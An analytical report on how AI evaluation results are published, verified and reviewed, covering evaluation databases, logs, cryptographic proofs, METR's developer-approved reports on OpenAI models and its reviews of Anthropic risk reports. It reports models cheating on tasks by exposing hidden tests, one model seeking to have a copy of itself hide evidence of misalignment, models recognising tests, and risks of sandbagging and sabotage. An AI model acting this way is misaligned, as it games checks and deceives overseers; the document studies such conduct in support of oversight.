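*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the database that supplies Evaluation Cards with scores. Its common file format helps readers see why two results differ. For example, LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, has published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 because the evaluators used different harnesses. The database keeps both scores so readers can see the discrepancy. It also records whether a high score is good, since 0.31 would be poor on a coding test but good on a measure of toxic language.

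Contributors to Every Eval Ever can leave many fields empty. The database can therefore include older results with little documentation, but a record may lack the details needed to explain a discrepancy. In May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models, about twice as many results and nearly four times as many models as in the June audit. Merging duplicate names may account for some of the difference.

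EvalCards (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) is a separate format with a similar name. Dhar and colleagues reviewed 68 papers and designed a short summary of the tests on a single model, covering languages, capabilities, safety and outside risk assessments. Their sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists 11 capability tests, six of them with no metric. The sections on safety tests and outside assessments contain only "N.A.". A reader of an ordinary report might not notice that these were missing. The card still doesn't show whether Alibaba never ran a test or ran it and left it out. Dhar and colleagues also want developers to provide a form for challenging their claims, name the team responsible for replying, and publish deadlines for its decisions.

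Eval Factsheets describe the method of an evaluation, so readers can judge a test before they look at anyone's score. Audit Cards do the same for an audit and help readers put the auditor's findings in context. Reuel and colleagues hope to link their records to Audit Cards once a working system exists. Unlike Evaluation Cards, neither format includes software to collect the information, so someone has to fill in each factsheet or card by hand.

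### Publishing the logs

An evaluation log lets readers recalculate a score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains Inspect, a widely used program for running evaluations. As AISI's *eval logs* explains, Inspect saves the data from each evaluation in a structured file. Every Eval Ever can convert these files into its own format and store the questions, answers and marks in a companion file. For an agent, that file can include every time it used a tool.

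Suppose model A answers 300 of 500 questions correctly and model B answers 320. A reader who has only the scores, 60% and 64%, has to treat them as independent. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is then:

4 ± 1.96 × √(60 × 40/500 + 64 × 36/500) ≈ 4 ± 6 points

Model B's lead could easily be chance. Now suppose the logs show that B solved 30 questions that A missed, A solved 10 that B missed, and the models had the same result on the other 460. The uncertainty now comes only from the 40 questions on which they differed:

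4 ± 1.96 × (100/500) × √(40 − 20²/500) ≈ 4 ± 2.5 points

The models and scores are the same as before, but with the logs a reader can be fairly confident that B is better on this kind of question.

Logs also help explain failures. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on how much computing an agent can use changes how capable it appears, and that a single score doesn't show this limit. A log can show whether the agent reached a wrong answer or ran out of computing budget. If it ran out, the low score is weak evidence that the agent lacks the ability.

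Evaluators can't publish every log, for the same reasons they withhold some test questions. Publishing a log also doesn't prove it is genuine, because a developer could edit the file or run the test on a different model from the one listed in the log.

### Proving a score without publishing the model

Cryptography can deal with this second problem while keeping the model secret. In a 2024 paper cited by Reuel and colleagues, South and colleagues proposed verifying evaluations with zk-SNARKs, which are short proofs that a calculation was done correctly. The proofs don't reveal the private data used in the calculation.

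The developer first publishes a commitment, which is a short code computed from the model's weights (the numbers set during training). Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and the developer cannot later pass off a different model as the one behind it. The developer then runs an agreed scoring program and generates a proof of a statement such as "the model behind this code scored 84% on this test". Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. The main obstacle is that generating the proof takes far more computing than running the test.

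Secure hardware is an alternative that takes fewer resources. The test runs in an isolated part of a processor, which records exactly what software it loaded and signs that record with a key built into the chip. Readers can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key instead of relying on the developer's account of what it ran. They still have to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has tampered with the chip.

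Either method could have exposed the mismatch between Meta's Llama 4 entry on Chatbot Arena and the model Meta released. Anyone could have computed the code for the downloadable version and found that it didn't match. But a developer can still prove a score for each of ten variants and publish only the best one, with a valid proof.

The same problem affects safety tests. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. On each run of a test, a dangerous model passes 20% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time. If the developer ran the test once and proves that the model passed, the chance of danger falls to:

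(0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 5%

If the developer was prepared to run the test up to five times and publish any pass, a dangerous model would succeed 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of the time, assuming the runs are independent. A safe model would almost always succeed. The chance of danger after a proven pass is then:

(0.20 × 0.67) / (0.20 × 0.67 + 0.80 × 1.00) ≈ 14%

The reader sees the same valid proof in both cases. A complete and genuine log of the successful run would not help the reader tell them apart, because it contains nothing about the other runs. Every Eval Ever gives a run its own identifier only if someone submits it.

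To spot a missing run, readers need a list of planned tests written before anyone knew the results. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to such a list, but it is one of the two fields that are empty for every benchmark. Alternatively, an outside organisation could keep the only copy of the questions and publish how many times each developer had used them.

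## METR's tests of OpenAI models: reports the developer must approve

METR runs its own tasks on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI doesn't choose which attempts count. But OpenAI had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) before METR could publish them, and METR's conclusions relied partly on statements by OpenAI that METR could not check.

### Access, approval and redactions

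METR had three weeks to test gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before it answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company supplied all the key background information METR asked for. For some tests, it also gave METR access to the model's reasoning traces, the text the model generates while working towards an answer.

METR tentatively judged it unlikely that GPT-5 would make AI researchers more than ten times faster, could seriously mislead them about its abilities or sabotage their work, or could survive on its own outside human control. It expected this to remain true after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR also pointed out that these dangers can arise while a company is using a model internally, so if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed.

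For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, its raw reasoning traces, and a "railfree" version, presumably one without some of the usual safeguards. It also provided updated answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR exercise and a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding harness.

METR opens its GPT-5.6 Sol report with a note about independence. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams "required review and approval of this post" because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR's GPT-5 report and its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, have similar notes.

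According to a footnote, as METR understood the arrangement, it had agreed informally with OpenAI that the review was to check for confidential material, not to approve conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It understood that it could freely publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

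Readers learned from a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum, what METR had cut from the GPT-5 report. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed three things: details and specific wording from a checklist of assurances by OpenAI, some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and context about an interim report METR sent the company on August 1. He repeated that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

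This list shows which parts of the argument readers can't check. They can't use the longer extracts to judge whether METR interpreted the model's reasoning correctly, and they can't see exactly what OpenAI promised. METR could honestly say that the cuts left its conclusions unchanged, since its staff had seen the full material. An outsider who saw only the public version might have reached a different conclusion, or had less confidence in the same one.

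### What a right to block means for readers

Suppose again that a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that an evaluator flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A reassuring report lowers the reader's estimate to 2.7%. If the developer blocks every alarming report and approves every reassuring one, a reassuring report still lowers the estimate to 2.7%, because readers see the same reassuring reports either way.

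What changes is the meaning of silence. An alarming report would have raised the estimate to 69%, but the reader never sees it. If the evaluator tests only half of all models and nobody outside knows which half, the reader can't tell a blocked report from a test that never happened:

P(dangerous | no report) = (0.10 + 0.09) / (0.50 + 0.13) ≈ 30%

The figures 0.10 and 0.50 represent the untested models, and 0.09 and 0.13 represent the models with blocked reports. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 published evaluation reports, 12 of them produced in partnership with developers. Because the list includes only published reports, it cannot show whether a developer has ever blocked one.

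Editing would do more damage to the reports that readers do see. If half of the alarming reports were edited to have reassuring conclusions, the chance of danger after a reassuring report would rise from 2.7% to about 13%. METR's statement that it didn't change its conclusions or tone is therefore the most valuable part of the note, though readers have to take METR's word for it. The statement also doesn't rule out that an evaluator writes more cautiously from the start because it knows the developer will review the draft.

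Readers have some reasons to believe METR. It takes no payment for these evaluations, although companies give it free access to their models. Its reports on OpenAI's models include unflattering findings, such as the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. A false capability score would also be risky to publish, because other researchers can run similar tests once a model is public, but they can't repeat the parts that relied on private reasoning traces or OpenAI's answers.

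### The assurance checklist

METR can measure how well a model does on its tasks, but it can't see how OpenAI trained the model or what the company's own staff can do with it. It therefore asked OpenAI to confirm several assumptions. The GPT-5 system card summarises them with examples of OpenAI's answers:

| METR's assumption | OpenAI's assertions about GPT-5 | What could go wrong if they were false |
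|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or put direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | A low score or an innocent-looking reasoning trace could be a product of the training |
| The model was not much better than earlier ones at sabotage or at underperforming on purpose | The results fitted the trend in training compute, and there was no particular reason to think the reasoning traces were harder to monitor than METR assumed | The model could fail tasks deliberately without METR noticing |
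| METR's results agreed with OpenAI's own evidence | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted them, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance | OpenAI's staff could be using a far more capable system than the one METR measured |

A false answer in the last row would have the same effect as weak elicitation. METR would have accurately measured what the model could do with METR's tools, but the score would be a poor guide to what the model could do inside OpenAI, where the risk of accelerated AI research arises.

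The later report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a longer table. In it, OpenAI also stated that it didn't rely on the model for critical safety work, and that the model could not perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. On elicitation, the company said only that it had shared any powerful techniques it knew of with METR, whereas it had previously asserted that none existed. The last row concerns METR's forecast of the next six months, and the public summary of OpenAI's answer is that the company "shared confidential information", so readers learn only that METR found the information adequate.

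METR wrote under the table that it had not independently verified these statements and assumed they were true. Its conclusion is therefore conditional, and readers need their own estimate of how likely the assurances are to hold. Suppose that the chance of danger is 2.7% if they do. If any of them is false, suppose the test tells the reader nothing and the chance goes back to 20%. A reader who is 90% confident in the assurances should then estimate:

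0.90 × 2.7% + 0.10 × 20% ≈ 4.4%

For a reader who is only 50% confident, the figure is about 11%. Ten of those 11 percentage points come from the chance that an assurance is false, which more testing of the kind METR did could not remove.

OpenAI's assurances are better evidence than silence, because a company that withholds an inconvenient fact can later claim that nobody asked, while a false answer to a direct question is harder to excuse. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) credits the GPT-5 checklist with increasing METR's confidence that the results were not misleading. The wording still leaves room for honest error. "No known evidence" depends on which employees OpenAI consulted, and "no direct training pressure" does not rule out indirect pressure, such as when rewards for final answers also affect the reasoning before them.

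METR could partly check some assumptions. An automated monitor reviewed 789 GPT-5 runs and found no clear evidence that the model had underperformed on purpose. But people who read some of the traces found that the model sometimes recognised it was being tested and changed its approach, and in one case it named METR's exact task. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tried OpenAI's Codex harness in case its own was limiting the model's performance. The model did considerably worse with Codex, although METR couldn't run the two harnesses on exactly the same tasks.

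These checks took place under time pressure. METR received its first version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4 and OpenAI's most important answers on November 10. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version METR had been testing and that METR should ideally repeat its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a draft report two days later.

METR says it received updated answers for GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't publish them or summarise them in a table. Readers of the newer report therefore know less about the assurances than readers of the GPT-5 system card did.

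### Three time horizons for one model

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so a model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take that person two hours, however long the model itself works.

To calculate it, METR has a model attempt software tasks of different lengths, with most of the human times coming from contractors who completed the tasks themselves. It then fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. If t is the human time for a task and h is the 50% horizon, the curve has this form:

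P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

The number k determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which gives a k of roughly 0.8. On this curve, the model would complete an eight-hour task about 29% of the time.

METR has to decide how to score a run in which the model cheats, by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. Some of its intermediate submissions included code that exposed information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

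METR normally counts such runs as failures. It calculated the horizon under two other rules as well, with very different results:

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What a reader might conclude from this figure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol is about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Sol can do nearly two weeks of a person's work |
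| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | Sol can do nearly seven weeks of a person's work and is far ahead of its rivals |

Suppose a model attempts ten day-long tasks, solves three without cheating, fails three without cheating and cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those runs (three out of six), and 70% if cheating counts as success. The same transcripts would therefore support a time horizon of under a day, exactly a day or over a day, respectively.

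Each rule for scoring cheating runs can mislead. Counting a cheating run as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it hasn't shown. Discarding it makes the model look better than it is if the model tends to cheat on tasks it can't solve, because the discarded runs would mostly have been failures.

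METR's suite also has few long tasks. METR (2026) expanded it to 228 tasks in January, and 31 of those took a person eight hours or more. Discarding Sol's cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. With so little evidence about where the model starts to fail, the fitted curve could cross 50% at a very wide range of task lengths, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

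The scoring rule had mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR confirmed 14 cheating runs out of 385, and counting them as failures reduced the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. If horizons double every four months, the faster of two trends METR considered, this difference equals about two months of progress, while the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours for Sol equals about 18 months.

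The choice also affects the argument about risk. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR judged that a horizon of 20 hours would still be too short for catastrophic danger from automated AI research or a model operating on its own. At 11.3 hours, Sol would be within that limit, but the confidence interval extends to 40 hours. At 71 or 270 hours, Sol would be over the limit, so METR would need another reason to call it safe, though it wouldn't necessarily be dangerous.

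METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The result depended too heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. METR also thinks that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes some support for this. In cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples, slightly less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, which did so in 15%.

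Besides cheating, wide confidence intervals make METR's estimates hard to compare. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) noted that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. So even if readers accept METR's usual scoring rule, they can't tell which of the two models is more capable. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added in November that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure".

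METR still reached a conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met the Critical threshold for self-improvement, the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. Because its own measurement was in doubt, METR took a good part of its evidence from OpenAI, in the form of other benchmark scores that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's summary of it identifies. METR also relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, but the trend can't settle the matter because one purpose of testing a new model is to find out whether it breaks the trend.

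METR found the model's visible misbehaviour partly reassuring. OpenAI had detected and reported incidents in which the model cheated or concealed what it had done, so METR thought the company would probably also notice more serious problems, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* questioned how reassuring this was. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, had found that Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have been less aware that it was being tested, or less likely to say so. METR acknowledged that ruling out hidden misbehaviour would take deep access to a company's internal systems, which evaluators don't get in ordinary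 pre-release tests.

### OpenAI's summaries of the same tests

Many readers will see METR's findings only in OpenAI's system cards. The GPT-5 card has a fairly full account, with METR's four conclusions, the time horizon and its confidence interval, and the table of assurances. It even includes METR's complaint that evaluations just before release come too late for some risks.

The GPT-5.6 card covers METR's tests in a single paragraph. OpenAI labels the paragraph as its own summary and links to METR's report. It says that Sol cheated unusually often, that METR therefore didn't consider the time horizon robust, and that METR judged the model unable to fully automate AI research. The paragraph leaves out all three horizon values and the examples of cheating.

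Someone who reads only the card can't tell whether the scoring rule changed the result by 10% or, as it did, by a factor of more than 20. One reason to omit the numbers is that METR itself didn't trust them, and readers might remember one and forget the warning. Publishing all three values with the warning would have avoided both problems.

OpenAI also added an explanation that isn't in METR's report, suggesting that the cheating might reflect better instruction following and training that makes the model more persistent. This may be right, and OpenAI cites internal experiments that suggest the same, but the explanation makes the behaviour sound like a side effect of an improvement. METR describes the behaviour as an undesirable tendency and mentions that the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Neither card's account of METR's work mentions that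 OpenAI had to approve METR's report.

### Different terms for Claude Opus 5.5

In September 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under different terms. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card and on METR's website. METR was again unpaid, and it had API access to the model for ten business days.

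Anthropic could edit any of the text, whereas METR had understood OpenAI's review as a check for confidential material. But METR signed off on the wording in Anthropic's system card, so readers of the card get a version METR accepted, rather than a paraphrase by the developer, as with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The disadvantage of a shared text is that readers have no separate account from METR to compare it with, and they can't see what Anthropic changed.

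METR asked whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It said it was not trying to verify whether the model met any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. It also did not assess the model's alignment.

Anthropic is less careful about this limit in the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for the model. It concludes that Claude Opus 5.5 is far from replacing its researchers, and that its internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. It adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". That can be true even though METR never tested the determination itself. A twofold acceleration could fall well short of a "dramatic" one, so a finding of no dramatic acceleration would fit both Anthropic's conclusion and its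 opposite. A reader who saw only the executive summary could easily take that statement about external testing as outside confirmation.

### How companies respond to outside findings

An outside evaluation can also be useful if it leads the developer to fix a problem. In November 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which looked for public evidence that this happens. The study covered 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models in 449 reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026.

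The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could be a safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each one, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented the response publicly and attributed it to the finding.

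They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

The 86% figure may include findings that companies acted on, since a company might fix a problem without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. It might have good reasons not to publicize a fix, because a detailed description of a new safeguard could help attackers. OpenAI's paragraph on METR's Sol evaluation would not count as a response by the study's definition, because it acknowledges and explains the cheating but doesn't describe a specific fix.

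The study's 1,120 findings also exclude any that never became public, such as when a developer blocks a report, or fixes a problem during testing and the evaluator then omits it. Leaving out blocked reports would make the public record look better than the full one, and leaving out early fixes would make it look worse, so it's unclear which way the 86% is biased.

When an evaluator reports that a model had a dangerous weakness during testing, readers usually don't learn whether the version they are using still has it. The Belfer Center compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for someone to verify the fixes.

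## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports: vouching for redacted evidence

When METR tested GPT-5, it ran its own tasks and drew its own conclusion from the results. METR has also reviewed arguments, written by Anthropic, that a particular risk from the company's models is low. It reads the unredacted argument, asks questions, and writes a review. The public gets the review and a redacted version of the argument. STREAM proposed this kind of attestation for withheld details of a test, while METR's reviews cover withheld parts of a whole argument about risk.

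A reviewer can examine things that no outside test would reveal, such as how the developer trained the model and what its staff have seen the model do. But the developer decides which claims to make, and the reviewer mostly looks for weaknesses in them, whereas an evaluator who runs tests can find problems that the developer's argument doesn't cover.

METR published three sets of reviews between October 2025 and May 2026. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion each time, but its reasons depended less and less on Anthropic's evidence.

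### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic wrote its first risk report as practice for requirements it might later face under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing catastrophic risks. The report covered the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged this risk to be very low but not completely negligible. They argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

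METR spent about two months reviewing Anthropic's report. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that the model was below a threshold for autonomy. Anthropic also completed an assurance checklist like the one OpenAI had filled in for GPT-5. METR published the checklist's questions but could not publish the answers.

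METR then tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. This is weak evidence, because even if a quarter of the relevant staff knew of a discrepancy, an interview with one randomly chosen employee would miss it 75% of the time.

A follow-up question was more productive. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning traces. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of the traces without giving them up. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. This case shows that a developer's assurance can be wrong even when the developer is willing to investigate it.

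METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had redacted, whether its stated reasons were right, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and justified. They covered, for example, how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ between generations. The public version marks each one.

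Only two of the hidden details mattered to METR's assessment. One was an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. The other was how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1, which the report also covered. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information with METR. Readers therefore know that an outsider considered the estimate and found that it supported the argument. But METR could not directly verify the estimate, so both METR and the reader rely on Anthropic for its accuracy.

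METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that a model might learn to recognise a test, or to conceal a bad motive, without reasoning about it in writing, and Anthropic's checks could then miss the problem. METR thought this unlikely for Opus 4, given the model's limited abilities, and the possibility lowered its confidence only slightly.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version lists 3 and 9. Anthropic fixed many of the problems between the two versions. This improved the report, but it also means readers of the final documents see a stronger argument than the one Anthropic first considered good enough to send for review.

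### Two versions of the report on Claude Opus 4.6

METR reviewed two versions of the next sabotage report, the one it received on February 11, 2026 and a revision from March 3, which let readers see what had changed. METR (2026) recommended the review of the February version because it covers the report as originally received.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR had access to non-public evidence, including five redacted passages, a draft of the internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It assessed the redactions more specifically than it had in the pilot. Anthropic had labelled four passages as intellectual property, and METR pointed out that one of these was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. It suggested adding "operational security" to the reason for redacting the fifth. METR thought that publishing any of the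 five would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much about the risk, although the company could have released some information from one passage with little harm. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

Anthropic's private answers changed more of the review than the redacted passages did, leading METR to drop or downgrade several objections. METR learned, for example, that an automated scan for harmful incentives had failed on 4% of the training environments, and that people at Anthropic had done a basic check of those environments. It also learned that a test of covert sabotage had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Readers know about both problems because METR mentioned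 them. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have put any of its private answers in the report.

METR again agreed with the conclusion, which was that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. It had two major disagreements with Anthropic:

- Anthropic's alignment tests might not have been sensitive enough, since the model could have recognised the artificial scenarios as tests. METR knew of some misbehaviour, including cheating on its own tasks, and suspected that there was more that nobody had found. It marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the tests.
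- Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do without human help. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

METR's review of the March version lists two significant and six minor objections that Anthropic's revision resolved. Most concerned the report's wording or reasoning, such as its failure to specify which abilities sabotage would require. Both major disagreements remained. Settling them would have taken new experiments, which are much harder to complete in three weeks than edits to the text.

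### Agreement with the conclusion but not with the evidence

The survey was even more important in the third case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers four kinds of catastrophic risk. METR reviewed the section on automated research and development, which covers the risk that AI could speed up research so much that it upsets the balance of power between countries or people lose control of the process. Anthropic rated this risk as very low because Opus 4.6 was not close to being able to fully automate research in important fields.

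Anthropic's own tests could no longer establish this. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research tasks. It scored 0.613 on another set, where Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. The company therefore relied mainly on the survey, in which it asked 16 technical staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. In its summary of the results, Anthropic wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold.

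For its review, METR saw the survey questions, details of how Anthropic followed up with participants, an internal review of the report, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows that the word "none" left out a lot of information.

Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer than "unlikely". According to the model's system card, three thought a replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In fact, one of them never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, although it saw only summaries of the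 conversations. But Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied a high risk, so it would have missed any employee who had answered "unlikely" because they misread the question.

The lowest answer participants could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 30%, which is not very low, the result would have been the same as if they had all put it at zero. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting participants write in any percentage.

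METR also thought the survey's wording could have influenced the answers. Participants read in the title and introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the heading above the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on programmers' productivity in surveys, because of its own earlier trials measuring that effect. The number of participants was a smaller concern. If they had been a random sample, zero out of 16 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 17% of the staff believing the model met the threshold.

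Two of METR's objections would apply even if the survey were perfect. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as cyberwarfare, without arguing that AI research would be automated first. It also treated the lack of full automation as enough to make the risk low. METR was uncertain about this, because a model that did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results could speed up progress enormously even if people still chose the direction.

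METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. METR (2026) explained that it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on the report alone. What persuaded it was evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated research in any dangerous field. Readers would have come away with different impressions depending on which documents they saw:

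| What the reader saw | Likely view of Opus 4.6 | Likely view of Anthropic's method |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's report | The risk is very low, and the staff surveyed agreed unanimously | It works, although it is becoming harder to use |
| METR's verdict that the risk is very low | The risk is very low, and an outsider has confirmed it | An outsider has checked it and found it sound |
| The report and the full review | The risk is very low, mainly because of evidence from after the release | It could not have shown this before the release |

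Someone who saw only METR's verdict would be right about Opus 4.6 but wrong about the method, and that mistake would matter for the next model. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% estimate that a model can automate research to a dangerous degree. Because the survey is weak, suppose it gives a reassuring result for 80% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones. The chance of danger after a reassuring survey is then:

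(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.16 / 0.92 ≈ 17%

Now suppose that outside tests and months of public use would look this reassuring for 5% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones. Adding this evidence lowers the estimate from 17% to about 1%. If Anthropic then announces a new model with the same survey result, a reader of both documents should go back to 17%, because nobody outside Anthropic has used the new model yet. A reader who thinks METR agreed because of the survey would stay near 1%. The rates are invented, but the two readers' estimates would differ with any rates that make the survey weak evidence and the later evidence strong.

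The corrections expected from Anthropic were minor by comparison. METR wrote an updated version of its review, assuming Anthropic would clarify that one participant had never answered directly and would call the improvements to the model's tools "modest", the word used in the survey. The updated review drops these two issues and keeps the others. It doesn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had by then.

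Anthropic's next Risk Report, from August 2026, addresses how AI can speed up research without fully automating it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company estimates that AI has made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. However, its clearest tests no longer show improvements between models.

### How much an attestation is worth

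A redaction on its own could hide anything. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the hidden passages in a report contain something that would undermine its conclusion. A reviewer reads them and raises no objection. If the reviewer would object in 90% of the cases where there was a real problem, and never otherwise, the chance falls to:

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 1.00) ≈ 1%

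If the reviewer would object in only half of those cases, for lack of expertise, time or independence, the chance falls only to about 5%. The reader now has to guess how good the reviewer is rather than what the hidden text contains. METR's detailed complaints about labels help with that guess, because they suggest that it read the passages closely and was willing to criticise Anthropic over small things.

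An attestation about redactions also covers only text that the developer wrote and then removed, so a report with no redactions can omit more of what a reader needs than a report with several. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on specific redactions in the section on automated research, so METR had none to judge. But that section relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic never included in the report, such as the survey's questions and the list of possible answers. METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

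A non-disclosure agreement also limited what METR could publish, and Anthropic reviewed each document before publication. Anthropic changed nothing in the pilot review or the May review. In March, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews, which METR hopes to replace with a right to redact sensitive details.

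This veto does less harm than OpenAI's right to block a report, because Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way. If the review had never appeared, readers would have had good reason to suspect a veto.

### Who reviews, and when Anthropic has to ask

Anthropic chose METR for all three reviews. A company that can pick its reviewer can pick a lenient one, or go back to one whose earlier verdicts it liked. METR takes no payment for its evaluations of models, but its reviews of Anthropic's reports don't mention payment. Even an unpaid reviewer needs the company's goodwill to get the same access next time.

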